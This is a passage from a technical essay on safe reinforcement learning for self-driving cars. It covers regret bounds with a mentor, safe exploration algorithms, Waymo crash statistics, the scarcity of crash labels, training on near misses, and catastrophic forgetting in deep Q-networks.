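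To let the agent carry knowledge from one input to another, they assume *local generalization*. If $x$ and $x'$ are similar, then doing in $x$ what the mentor would do in $x'$ is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in $x$ itself:

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

Even with both kinds of help, the goal cannot be achieved in general. They prove in their first theorem that if an algorithm asks questions on an ever smaller share of its steps, its worst-case expected regret goes to 1. This holds even if the agent knows $L$ and the whole sequence of inputs in advance.

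The proof uses a world with many small, unrelated risks. Inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the interval is divided into $f$ equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is right. The right action is safe throughout the section, while the wrong one is safe only at the edges, with its risk rising to $L/(2f)$ in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the right action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization, and a question asked in one section gives no information about the others.

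The number of sections must be larger than the number of questions but smaller than the number of steps. With fewer sections than questions, the agent could ask about every section. With as many sections as steps, each wrong action carries so little risk that an agent that is wrong every time still survives with a probability of at least $e^{-L/2}$, or 61 percent for $L=1$. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore use the square root of the product of these two numbers. For a million steps and 1,000 questions, this gives about 31,600 sections. The agent can ask about at most 1,000 of them, so it has to guess in 97 percent of the world and is wrong half the time there. With $L=1$, each wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 126,000, but over the whole run the agent has about a 2 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 100 percent for the mentor.

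Outcome labels would hardly help this agent even if it had them. Every label before the first catastrophe is "safe", whether the action was right or wrong. The agent visits each section about 32 times, and even if it is wrong on every visit, its chance of a catastrophe there is only about 1 in 4,000. Surviving a section is therefore almost no evidence that the agent chose correctly. The construction is artificial because the right action changes at random from one section to the next, and real roads have more pattern.

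### When asking for help is enough

The second theorem applies when the mentor's policy belongs to a class of policies that the agent knows and that isn't too rich. One measure of richness is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs for which every possible assignment of two actions matches some policy in the class. The class "brake whenever the gap is below some fixed distance" has a VC dimension of 1, because no policy in it brakes at the larger of two gaps and drives on at the smaller. In the impossibility proof, the VC dimension equals the number of sections and so grows without limit.

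A finite VC dimension $d$ is enough if the inputs are also *smooth*, meaning that no region of inputs is more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution. If an adversary can choose each input exactly, a finite *Littlestone dimension* is enough. This is the number of mistakes such an adversary can force on the best possible learner. The braking class has an infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary can keep choosing gaps ever closer to the threshold. Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that the problem is still solvable for at least some classes with a finite VC dimension and an infinite Littlestone dimension, but they leave the general case open.

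Under either condition, an algorithm with two parts succeeds. One part keeps a weight for each candidate policy. It asks the mentor at random moments, lowers the weight of every policy that disagreed, and proposes an action by drawing a policy according to the weights. The other part checks the proposal before the agent acts on it. It looks for the nearest earlier input at which the mentor, when asked, took the same action. If that input is too far away, the agent asks for help instead. When the inputs have $n$ dimensions, the expected regret in the smooth case is at most of the order

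$$\frac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T,$$

which goes to zero. The number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, which is more slowly than $T$.

The agent still makes mistakes under this guarantee, and it makes more of them the longer it runs. In one dimension, leaving out constants and logarithms, it makes about 100 mistakes in a run of a million steps and asks for help on about 100,000 of the steps. Each mistake happens in a situation close to one where the mentor took the same action, so it carries a risk of at most about 1 in 10,000. The total risk is therefore at most about 1 percent. A longer run requires more caution at every step, so the agent must know the length of the run in advance or use a standard workaround.

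In driving, the constant $L$ depends on how cautious the mentor is, and a cautious mentor is safer to copy inexactly. Suppose the car approaches an obstacle at 20 m/s, needs 25 metres to stop and covers 2 metres between decisions, and that entering an irrecoverable state counts as a catastrophe. A mentor who brakes at the last possible moment still drives on with 28 metres left. An agent that copies this with 26 metres left is certain to crash, so safety falls from 1 to 0 over 2 metres and $L$ is at least 0.5 per metre. If the mentor instead begins to brake with 40 metres left, the nearest example of driving on is at 42 metres. That is 16 metres from the state where the agent would crash, so an $L$ of about 0.06 per metre is enough.

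The guarantee measures the agent against its mentor, so it offers little protection if the mentor is dangerous. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application where no reliably safe mentor exists.

### Adding reward, and the cost of many dimensions

A car that only had to avoid catastrophe could stay in the garage. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to an agent that must also earn reward, in a Markov decision process with irreversible changes, infinitely many states and no resets. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state but follows a separate path. In the Heaven or Hell problem, this means comparing an agent in Hell with a mentor in Heaven at every later step, so one wrong choice puts the agent $T-1$ points behind. Average regret is a meaningful standard in this setting because an irreversible early mistake keeps the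 average high forever.

The paper proves that if an algorithm's total regret for avoiding catastrophe is at most $R$, its regret for reward is at most $(T+1)R$. Since $R$ goes to zero, the average regret for reward does too. With local generalization and the same conditions on the policy class, both the regret for reward and the number of questions grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$.

That exponent is close to 1 unless $n$ is small. Ignoring constants again, an agent in one dimension asks for help on 3 percent of its first million steps, and the share falls to 1 percent after 100 million. In ten dimensions it asks on 53 percent of the first million, and the share reaches 1 percent only after $10^{44}$ steps. The positions and speeds of ten surrounding vehicles, measured along and across the road, already make forty dimensions. These figures are upper bounds, and an agent in a well-behaved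 world might need far less help. Plaut and colleagues describe the bound as barely sublinear when $n$ is large and say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The algorithm also requires a perfect measure of how similar two states are. They expect that starting with recorded data could considerably reduce the number of requests for help, since the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking.

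### Starting from a policy known to be safe

Most guarantees for constrained Markov decision processes don't require a mentor, but they do require an initial policy that is already safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell cite two algorithms that satisfy initially unknown safety constraints. Both need a policy that satisfies the constraints by a margin, periodic resets and a cost that the agent can observe. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a recent example, an algorithm that runs only the known safe policy in its first phase and, with high probability, only safe policies after that.

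Liaw and Plaut explain that if the harm from any one step is bounded and the safe policy stays below the limit on average harm by a known margin, the agent can explore aggressively with some known probability. Suppose the limit is one crash per hundred drives and the safe policy crashes once in 200. The agent can then try an unknown policy in about one drive out of 199, even if that policy crashes every time, because the average still meets the limit. "Zero constraint violation" in such a theorem can therefore include crashes. If the limit is zero, there is no margin, and the agent can't explore this way.

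*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) introduces SOOPER, an algorithm that uses the safe policy more selectively. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost that would follow if the agent took the action and then switched to the safe policy. If the total reaches the limit, the safe policy acts instead. The estimate is higher where the agent's model of the world is uncertain, so the safe policy takes over less often as the model improves. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every training episode satisfies the constraint on expected cost, and also tested the method on real hardware. The proof assumes a safe policy at the start, a reset after each episode, and known limits on how abruptly the dynamics and costs can change.

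A safe fallback has to work wherever the agent might need it. Wendl and colleagues criticize an earlier method, MASE, for assuming an emergency stop that can in effect halt time in any state, an action unavailable to a car moving at 20 m/s.

### An oracle for actions the agent did not take

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) uses the labels closest to those a human reviewer could give. Its algorithm, SABRE, learns from "safe" or "unsafe" labels that it requests from an oracle between episodes. The oracle can judge any action in a state the agent has visited, including actions the agent didn't take. A driving reviewer in this role would look at a recorded moment when the car stayed behind a lorry and predict whether overtaking would have been safe, so the label wouldn't record an outcome.

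SABRE keeps every candidate safety rule that fits the labels so far and follows only policies that are safe under all of them. It uses these policies to reach states where the candidates classify an action differently, then asks the oracle to label that action. Each label rules out some candidates and may allow new policies. If the true rule is among the candidates and the agent starts with one safe policy, it never takes an unsafe action, and with high probability it ends up with a policy close to the best safe one. Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE in a small simulated task with five steps per episode. In five runs of 7,000 episodes each, it took no unsafe actions and requested labels for about 0.2 percent of the state-action pairs it encountered. A standard algorithm without safety measures took many unsafe actions.

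The safety guarantee doesn't hold if the true rule isn't among the candidates, which Bennett and colleagues call a major limitation. Their example of a safe policy is a cleaning robot that doesn't move. For other applications, they suggest ending the episode early or letting an expert take control.

### Expanding a safe set

Another family of methods, which goes back to the SafeOpt algorithm of 2015, starts from a few situations known to be safe and expands outward. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), a recent example, assumes that each state has a danger score, that a state is safe if its score doesn't exceed a threshold, and that the score can't change faster than a known rate $L$ from one state to the next. The agent tracks an upper and a lower bound on each score and treats a state as safe only if the upper bound doesn't exceed the threshold.

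A car is learning how fast it can take a wet bend with a radius of 62 metres, where the tyres lose grip at a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s². At 40 km/h it measures 2.0 m/s². If the designer knows that the acceleration rises by at most 0.2 m/s² for each extra km/h, then 50 km/h must be safe. There the car measures 3.1 m/s², which permits another 4.5 km/h. The steps shrink as the car approaches the true limit of about 57 km/h, and it never crosses that limit. If the designer had wrongly assumed a maximum of 0.1 m/s² for each extra km/h, the first step would have allowed 60 km/h and the car would have slid off the road.

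The method works because acceleration is a graded measurement that rises before anything goes wrong. A collision flag would read 0 at every speed up to the limit and then jump to 1, so no finite $L$ would describe it. Bennett and colleagues similarly argue that yes-or-no labels leave the whole region between known safe and known unsafe cases in doubt, whereas numerical labels allow the agent to extrapolate.

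The size of the state space is another obstacle. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) presents an algorithm that expands its certified set faster than the baseline with much less computation, and proves that exploration ends after a finite number of steps. In the worst case, however, the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of states, which is enormous for a car in traffic.

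### Which premise each assumption denies

Each of these guarantees gives up at least one of the four premises, and most give up two or more.

| Assumption | Premise it denies | Relied on by |
|---|---|---|
| A mentor the agent can ask | An action's outcome is the only evidence about it | Plaut, Zhu and Russell; Plaut and colleagues; Cohen and colleagues |
| An oracle that judges actions not taken | An action's outcome is the only evidence about it | Bennett and colleagues |
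| A reset after each episode | Some outcomes cannot be undone | Wendl and colleagues |
| Similar situations carry similar risks | Outcomes elsewhere say nothing about an untried action | Plaut, Zhu and Russell; Plaut and colleagues; Liaw and Plaut; Wendl and colleagues; *Safe Stochastic Explorer* |
| The true safety rule is among known candidates | Outcomes elsewhere say nothing about an untried action | Bennett and colleagues |
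| A safe policy, a safe starting set or the option to abstain | No action is certain to be safe | *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*; Wendl and colleagues; Bennett and colleagues; Liaw and Plaut; *Safe Stochastic Explorer* |

A reset lets the learner start again after a crash, but it undoes the harm only if the crash happened in simulation. A safe backup policy helps only if it takes over while the car can still avoid the crash. At 20 m/s, that means at least 25 metres before the obstacle, and someone has to know that distance before the first crash.

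## How rare crashes are, and what near misses add

Outcome labels arrive late, and they are also scarce for a fleet that already drives well. Waymo runs driverless taxis in five US metropolitan areas and publishes its crash record on a safety hub. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the same places would have had 3.77 per million miles, after correcting for injury crashes not reported to the police. Over the full distance, these rates amount to about 182 injury crashes for Waymo, compared with an estimated total of about 1,023 for human drivers.

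The hub lists 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than the human estimate, a reduction of 95 percent. That works out to about three such crashes for Waymo, where human drivers would have had about 58. The city figures are consistent with two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. The exact rate is uncertain because three is a small count. The 95 percent confidence interval for the long-run average over this distance is 0.6 to 8.8 crashes.

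These rates are even lower when counted per decision. If a car averages 20 miles per hour and makes ten decisions a second, an injury crash happens about once in 2.7 billion decisions, or once in 8.5 years of non-stop driving. A crash with a serious injury happens about once in 163 billion decisions, or once in 500 years.

Splitting the injury crashes by kind makes the labels scarcer still:

| Kind of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
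|---|---|---|
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Vehicles collide at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Vehicles collide sideways | 68 | 12 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |

Seven pedestrian injuries in 271 million miles is an excellent safety record, but seven examples are very few to train on, and each could have a different cause.

Many of the labels also concern somebody else's driving, because Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that Waymo's driverless cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were themselves rear-ended only 40 percent less often. So in most of the 88 front-to-rear crashes in the table, another driver probably ran into the Waymo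 car, which can learn little from those crashes about what to do differently.

How safe the fleet looks depends on which crashes are counted. It has about 19 times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, and 5.6 times fewer crashes with any injury. Teoh and colleagues counted crashes serious enough to report to the police and found a rate 68 percent lower, or about three times fewer. To do this, they had to read crash narratives and judge whether a reasonable person would have called the police, a method they describe as unsustainable as the number of incidents grows. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), there is no common standard for safety claims about self-driving cars because reporting is inconsistent.

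### The curse of rarity

A neural network learns by following a *gradient*, which measures how much a small change to each parameter would improve the objective. The algorithm can't compute the true gradient, so it estimates it by averaging the contributions of a sample of data. Liu and Feng (2024) proved in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* how poor this estimate can be when only a tiny share of the data matters.

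Let $X_i$ be one of $n$ samples and $Y_i$ its contribution to the gradient. Divide all possible samples into ordinary ones, $A$, and critical ones, $B$, and let $\mathbb 1_B(X_i)$ be 1 for a critical sample and 0 for an ordinary one. The usual estimate $\tilde\mu$ averages everything. The alternative $\hat\mu$ uses the same $n$ samples but sets the ordinary contributions to zero:

$$\tilde\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y_i,\qquad \hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y_i\,\mathbb 1_B(X_i).$$

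The theorem has two conditions. Ordinary samples must contribute nothing on average, $\mathbb E[Y\,\mathbb 1_A(X)]=0$. For each parameter $k$, the squared size of a contribution must also be unrelated to whether the sample is critical, $\mathbb E[Y_k^2\,\mathbb 1_B(X)]=\mathbb E[Y_k^2]\,P(B)$. Both estimates are then correct on average, but

$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde\mu_k)\ \ge\ 10^{r}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_k),\qquad r=-\log_{10}P(B).$$

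To prove this, let $p$ be $P(B)$, $m$ be $\mathbb E[Y_k^2]$ and $g$ be the true gradient. The variance of the usual estimate is $(m-g^2)/n$, and that of the critical-only estimate is $(pm-g^2)/n$. Dividing the second variance by $p$ gives $(m-g^2/p)/n$, which can't exceed $(m-g^2)/n$ because $p$ is at most 1. With only the first condition, the theorem still implies that $\tilde\mu$ is at least as noisy as $\hat\mu$, but it doesn't give the size of the difference.

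Suppose one decision in a million is critical, so $r=6$. Each critical decision pushes a parameter up by 1, while ordinary decisions push it up or down by 1 at random and cancel out on average. The true gradient is one millionth. After 100 million decisions, or 116 days of driving, the usual estimate has a typical error of one ten-thousandth, which is a hundred times the gradient. The critical-only estimate is off by about a tenth of the gradient. To reach the same accuracy, the usual estimate needs a million times as much data, or about 317,000 years of driving.

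The problem is worse for real fleets than in the example. If the 30 decisions before each of Waymo's injury crashes are the critical ones, $r$ is about 8. The calculation also treats samples as independent, but the 30 decisions before a crash are nearly copies of each other.

Discarding the ordinary data removes noise but adds no critical data. If one decision in a million is critical, a batch of 10,000 decisions has a 99 percent chance of containing none, in which case the critical-only estimate is exactly zero.

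Neither condition holds exactly for a car that is learning to drive. Liu and Feng justify the first condition for a different task, in which the learner controls the other vehicles and has to find manoeuvres that endanger the car under test. Uneventful traffic contains almost no information about how to do that. But a driving agent gets most of its reward and learns to keep its lane in uneventful traffic, so the first condition is plausible only for the part of the gradient that comes from the safety cost.

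Even there, the estimate depends heavily on where the designer sets the boundary of $B$. As with Lipton and colleagues' danger states, if the window before impact is too short, it contains only states in which the car can no longer avoid the crash. The estimate then leaves out the decision that caused the crash, so the first condition fails and the critical-only estimate is wrong on average, however little noise it has.

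Liu and Feng defend the second condition mainly for the start of training, when the parameters are random and contributions of all sizes occur everywhere. Later in training, a network that handles ordinary traffic well needs little correction there. If ordinary decisions push the parameter by 0.1 instead of 1, the ratio in the example falls from a million to about 10,000. So the theorem probably overstates the penalty for a mature system, though the penalty is still large. Liu and Feng also say that neither condition is strictly required in practice.

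Another consequence of the theorem, which they point out, is that a safer driver produces fewer critical events and so has less to learn from. A fleet with the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles collects 100 such labels in 27 million miles. At Waymo's rate, that takes 149 million miles, or 5.6 times as far. The driving needed for a given accuracy grows by the same factor if the learner uses only critical data, and by the square of that factor, about 32, if it averages over all its data. A larger fleet can make up for some of this, but old labels still become less relevant as the software changes, and a network may lose what it learned from earlier crashes once new ones stop arriving.

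People are a counterexample to the curse of rarity. Liu and Feng note that a person typically learns to drive in under a hundred hours, usually without crashing. They suggest that models with better general reasoning could escape the curse in the same way, by carrying over knowledge from outside driving. The argument about first catastrophes assumes that outcomes elsewhere give no information about an untried action, and this assumption would not hold for such a model. For example, it could learn that children run after balls without hitting a child. But it is hard to test whether a given model has carried that knowledge over, because the situations that would reveal a gap are rare, just as crashes are.

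### What crash-free miles prove

Driving a long way without a crash gives a statistical upper bound on the crash rate. If the chance of a crash is $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is about $e^{-\lambda n}$, which falls to 5 percent when $\lambda n = 3$. After $n$ miles without a crash, one can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about $3/n$.

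The best-known use of this rule is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation. The United States then had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles, and estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier cites the report as an argument for measures other than side-by-side comparison.

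Ten years later, Waymo has driven almost exactly that distance, though in 2024 Liu and Feng could still call a test of hundreds of millions of miles impractical. Its record doesn't fit the zero-death calculation neatly, because the headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries and compare them with human driving on city streets, while the national death rate includes motorways. For serious injuries, though, the statistical evidence of a reduction is now fairly clear. Even if Waymo's long-run average is 8.8 crashes and bad luck had no part in the human estimate of 58, the reduction is still about 85 percent.

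Such evidence averages over the fleet's past driving, and the software changes faster than the fleet can accumulate miles. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. A new software version judged only on its own record would need to drive 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it beats this rate. In practice, most of the old evidence probably still applies because most of the software is unchanged, but deciding how much applies requires an argument about the code rather than the mileage.

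The rule is even less informative about a particular fault. Cruise's five million miles without a pedestrian injury ruled out a rate above 0.6 per million miles. By the company's later estimate, collisions of the kind that exposed its faulty software are 6 to 60 times rarer than that.

### Near misses as additional labels

The car that approached an obstacle at 20 m/s had a near miss when it braked at 1.7 seconds and crashed when it braked at 1.8. If the log records how close the car came to the obstacle, and not only whether it crashed, the two drives together show that the last chance to stop fell between those times. Crash data alone would contain only examples of braking too late.

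Near misses are also far more common than crashes. In slides from a talk, Liu (2023) put detected near misses at more than 100 times the number of crashes in recorded traffic. He has since given a ratio of a thousand for simulated testing. The two figures needn't conflict, because the ratio depends on how near miss is defined and on how complete the crash count is. Liu's slides mention crashes verified with police reports, and Waymo cites a US government estimate that 60 percent of property-damage crashes are never reported to the police.

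If near misses count as critical and are a thousand times as common as crashes, $r$ in the theorem falls by 3. If every near miss also carries a small constraint cost, a constrained learner's Lagrange multiplier starts to rise before the first crash.

Liu's research group at the University of Michigan built its method on this idea in two steps. The first, *Dense reinforcement learning* (2023), tested cars by training the surrounding vehicles to create danger for them. To make that training efficient, it edited the recorded drives. According to Michigan Engineering (2023), the method drops the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected and keeps the moments that demand action, such as another driver running a red light. It then joins the remaining critical states as if they had followed one another.

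Joining the critical decisions together matters as much as dropping the rest. Suppose a ten-minute drive has 6,000 decisions, 40 of them critical, and ends in a crash. With a discount factor of 0.99, the crash has almost no weight at the first critical decision if 6,000 steps separate the two. When only the critical decisions are kept and joined, 40 steps separate them, and the crash keeps two thirds of its full weight.

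A test in which other drivers attack the car does not directly measure the crash rate in normal traffic, so the method has to correct for the attacks. If a dangerous cut-in happens in one encounter out of 10,000 on the road and in one out of ten in the test, each test crash after a cut-in counts as a thousandth of a crash. If 10,000 test encounters produce 50 such crashes, the estimate for the road is 5 per million encounters. At that rate, a fleet would need ten million encounters on the road to have 50 such crashes. Michigan Engineering says the method reduces test miles by 99.9 percent.

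*Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning* (*Nature Communications*, 2026) later applied dense learning to the driving agent itself. Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* describes the problem the study addressed as a seesaw. Developers find a failure and train on simulated variations of it, and later another side of the same failure appears, or an entirely new one. Training mostly on crashes seems to encourage this, because the agent sees many crashes but few examples of getting out of trouble. Liu's team combined crashes with near misses, in which, Liu says, the vehicle got through the situation successfully.

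According to the university, tests at its Mcity track demonstrated a 90 percent improvement in the vehicle's safety performance, though a photo caption gives the figure as "up to 90%". The figure is hard to interpret because the account gives neither the measure nor the baseline. A 90 percent reduction in crashes per mile of normal traffic would be a tenfold gain on the road, but the same reduction in failures during staged emergencies could mean much less if those emergencies resemble each other more than real ones do. To isolate what near misses add, the baseline would have to be an agent trained only on crashes, rather than one with no special safety training.

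Other work broadly supports this, though the effects are modest. *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (2024) objects that attacking vehicles in simulators mostly aim to cause collisions. It alternates between training the car and training its attacker, and steers the attacker toward near misses, on the theory that a learner does best against an opponent slightly more capable than itself. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) compares training on attacks the car could have escaped with training on attacks of any kind. In an unavoidable crash, the car is penalized even though it had no better action to take, so one would expect escapable attacks to teach more. The crash rate in testing was 14.8 percent after training on escapable attacks, 16.0 percent after training on attacks of any kind and 18.7 percent after training on replayed traffic,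 but with margins of error of 1.3 to 2.7 points, the ranges overlap. The gain in learning speed was clearer, as training on escapable attacks brought the crash rate below 16 percent in 27 percent fewer steps.

Crash data can also be useful if the training method can learn from it properly. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration*, point out that planners trained by imitation make poor use of collisions, since a program that copies recorded drivers would learn to reproduce the crash. They added safety measures to the training objective, generated collision scenes from written prompts and filtered them by rules. Planning in collision-prone situations improved by 56 percent over earlier planners, without getting worse in ordinary driving. Like most results in this area, this one depends on the generated scenes resembling real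 dangerous ones.

In a near miss, the last action was right because it avoided the crash, but something before it was probably wrong because the car should not have needed that action. If an agent learns only that the manoeuvre succeeded, it may come to treat stopping a metre short as acceptable. Penalising every close approach may instead teach it to brake early or never to merge. The right penalty for a near miss depends on how often similar ones end in a crash, which has to be measured.

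### How near is near

A *surrogate safety measure* estimates danger from motion, without a crash. The most familiar is *time to collision* (TTC), the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and direction. For a car that is following another at a distance $d$, with speeds $v_f$ for the follower and $v_l$ for the leader, it is

$$\mathrm{TTC}=\frac{d}{v_f-v_l}\qquad\text{if } v_f>v_l,$$

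and infinite otherwise. A log of positions and speeds is enough to compute it at every moment, and a designer can call anything below, say, 1.5 seconds a near miss.

The same time to collision (TTC) can leave enough room to stop at one speed and too little at another. With brakes that slow the car at 8 m/s², a car at 10 m/s that is 1.5 seconds from a stationary obstacle has 15 metres left and needs about 6 to stop. At 30 m/s it has 45 metres left and needs 56, so it is already too late to avoid the collision by braking. TTC also ignores what might happen next. A car that follows a lorry at 30 m/s with a gap of 5 metres has an infinite TTC as long as their speeds match. If the lorry brakes hard and the car takes half a second to respond, the car travels 15 metres before it starts to brake, which is three times the original gap.

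Another problem with moderately low values of time to collision (TTC) is that almost none of them are followed by a crash. Suppose a car drops below a TTC of 3 seconds once a mile, below 1 second once in 10,000 miles, and has an injury crash once in 1.5 million miles. Suppose also that TTC falls below both thresholds before every crash. The chance of an injury crash is then one in 1.5 million for an approach below 3 seconds and one in 150 for an approach below 1 second. At 3 seconds everybody still has time to react, so the outcome depends mostly on whether they do, and TTC doesn't measure whether a driver is looking at a phone or a detector has missed a cyclist.

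A loose definition of a near miss produces many labels that each carry little information, and tightening it makes the labels more informative but almost as rare as crashes. A ratio of a thousand near misses to one crash therefore doesn't multiply the useful data by a thousand. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that crash prediction must still learn from events that did not happen, and with so few crashes to learn from, it is hard to see an alternative. How to weigh those events remains an open question.

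### From near misses to a crash rate

Extreme value theory offers one answer. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river levels, and the same mathematics can extrapolate from close approaches to collisions. Take every encounter in which TTC fell below 1.5 seconds and record the shortfall $y$, meaning how far below 1.5 it went. A collision is a shortfall of 1.5. Under fairly general conditions, shortfalls beyond a strict enough threshold follow approximately

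$$P(\text{shortfall}>y)=\Big(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi},$$

where the scale $\sigma$ describes how large shortfalls typically are and the shape $\xi$ describes how quickly the extreme ones die out. When $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$.

Suppose a fleet has 10,000 such encounters per million miles and $\sigma$ is 0.15 seconds. With $\xi=0$, the predicted rate is $10{,}000\times e^{-10}$, or 0.45 collisions per million miles. With $\xi=0.1$, it is 9.8. With $\xi=-0.1$, it is zero, because the formula then has an upper limit at 1.5 seconds, which makes collisions impossible. After 100 encounters, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.1, so the same data can fit both a rate of 9.8 collisions per million miles and a rate of zero.

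After 10,000 encounters, the standard error falls to about 0.01. Leaving aside the uncertainty in $\sigma$, one standard error either way gives a range of 0.27 to 0.73 collisions per million miles. The fleet would need to drive a million miles to collect that many encounters, and would more likely than not have no collisions over that distance. With no collisions, we could conclude from the count only that the rate is below about 3 per million miles. Near misses can therefore be much better than crashes for estimating a rate.

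Extrapolating from near misses to crashes works only if a crash is a near miss with slightly less room. That assumption is reasonable when a car brakes a fraction late behind another. It is much less reasonable when the gap is usually comfortable and a crash happens because a sensor misses something entirely. Such crashes aren't the extreme end of a range of near misses, so a curve fitted to near misses will predict too few of them.

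Another approach learns what counts as close from ordinary driving instead of using fixed thresholds. A model trained on many recorded encounters estimates how much space people usually leave for each combination of speeds, directions and road layout. It then scores a new encounter by how unusual its spacing is. A gap of 5 metres is normal in a queue at walking pace but extremely unusual at 30 m/s, so the model would flag the tailgater that TTC misses. The training needs no crashes or human verdicts, so it can use recordings of uneventful driving.

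However, the model measures how rare a behavior is. If most drivers on a stretch of road follow too closely, the model will score that as normal there. It may score a robot taxi as strange for waiting longer than people do, even though the taxi is safe. Turning a score into a probability of collision still requires assuming a curve like the one above or comparing scores with actual crashes. Waymo's record might have enough front-to-rear crashes (88) for such a comparison, but its seven crashes involving pedestrians are hardly enough.

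### Crashes with no near miss before them

Critics of surrogate measures can still object that near misses and crashes may have different causes. If most near misses come from assertive merging and most serious crashes from undetected pedestrians, an agent trained on near misses will merge more cautiously but hit as many pedestrians as before. The overall near-miss rate would fall, and the unchanged risk to pedestrians would go unnoticed until the next serious crash.

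A partial reply is that near misses can be useful for training even if they don't predict how often crashes happen. They only have to make the policy safer, and leaving more room rarely makes it less safe. This works well for hazards the car can detect in advance, such as the loss of grip in a wet bend.

Light contacts also help make up for the scarcity of serious crashes, because they provide real outcome labels with little damage. Of the reported Waymo crashes that didn't involve a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, 41 percent changed the speed of the vehicles involved by less than one mile per hour, which usually means a dent or a scratch. These contacts can reveal failures that a distance measure would miss, such as a misjudged mirror or an unseen bollard. But most happen at low speed and share few causes with crashes that seriously injure someone at an intersection.

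Neither reply covers the fault in the Cruise car, which was in the subsystem that misread the collision. Only a collision could exercise that code. A fleet could have logged any number of near misses, scored each of them perfectly and learned to leave more room for pedestrians without correcting the fault. The only way to exercise the code without injuring anybody was to stage a collision.

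## Whether a mistake, once made, stays learned

A self-driving agent that runs on a neural network can repeat a mistake, because the network can lose what it learned from a crash once the agent stops crashing. A car that has hit a stationary obstacle may therefore hit one in the same way again.

### How the lesson fades

When a learner keeps a separate value for each state in a table, the value for a state changes only when the agent visits that state, so a low value after a crash stays low. A car has far too many possible states for a table, so its agent uses a network, in which the same parameters produce the values of all states. An update that improves the estimate for an empty motorway also slightly shifts the estimate for the last 20 metres before an obstacle. New examples of the crash would correct the shift, but a policy that has learned to avoid the obstacle no longer produces any.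 Researchers call this loss of knowledge *catastrophic forgetting*.

Storing old data helps only for a while. If the replay buffer holds the latest million steps, a crash drops out of it after 28 hours of driving at ten decisions a second. If the buffer keeps everything, the crash stays in it but is rarely sampled. After ten million steps, the 30 decisions before a crash make up three in every million, so a learner that samples 64 steps per update will draw one of them about once every 5,200 updates. As Lipton and colleagues point out, a large crash penalty doesn't help either, because it disappears from the data along with the crash.

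The Lagrange multiplier has a similar weakness by design. It falls while the agent stays under the safety limit, until the penalty is again too small to discourage risky driving.

### Adventure Seeker

Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the forgetting in deep reinforcement learning in a paper first published in 2016 and revised in 2018. They ask the reader to imagine a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians every so often to remember that this is undesirable. Their experiments use the deep Q-network (DQN), then a standard algorithm, which estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards.

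In the toy problem Adventure Seeker, a player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right. The player's position is a number between 0 and 1, and each episode starts somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. On each turn the player moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise of about the same size, and earns a reward equal to the new height. A player who goes past either end falls off, which ends the episode and counts as a catastrophe. The best policy is to move left when above some threshold near the top and right when below it.

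The DQN quickly learns a good policy that avoids the edge. With further training, it collapses to a policy that moves right from every position, which takes a player in the middle of the hill over the edge in about 50 turns. It drifts right because the reward increased in that direction across the positions the player visited recently. A network fitted to those positions will extend the trend past the edge unless its training data also includes falls. The same could happen with speed in a car that earns more reward the faster it goes.

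The same thing happened on Cart-Pole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. A perfect policy never drops the pole, but the DQN settled at a constant rate of catastrophes per turn. Both tasks are tiny and the algorithm is old, so the results can't show how fast a modern driving agent would forget. But the mechanism requires only a shared network and training data that change with the agent's policy, and many current agents have both.

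### Intrinsic fear

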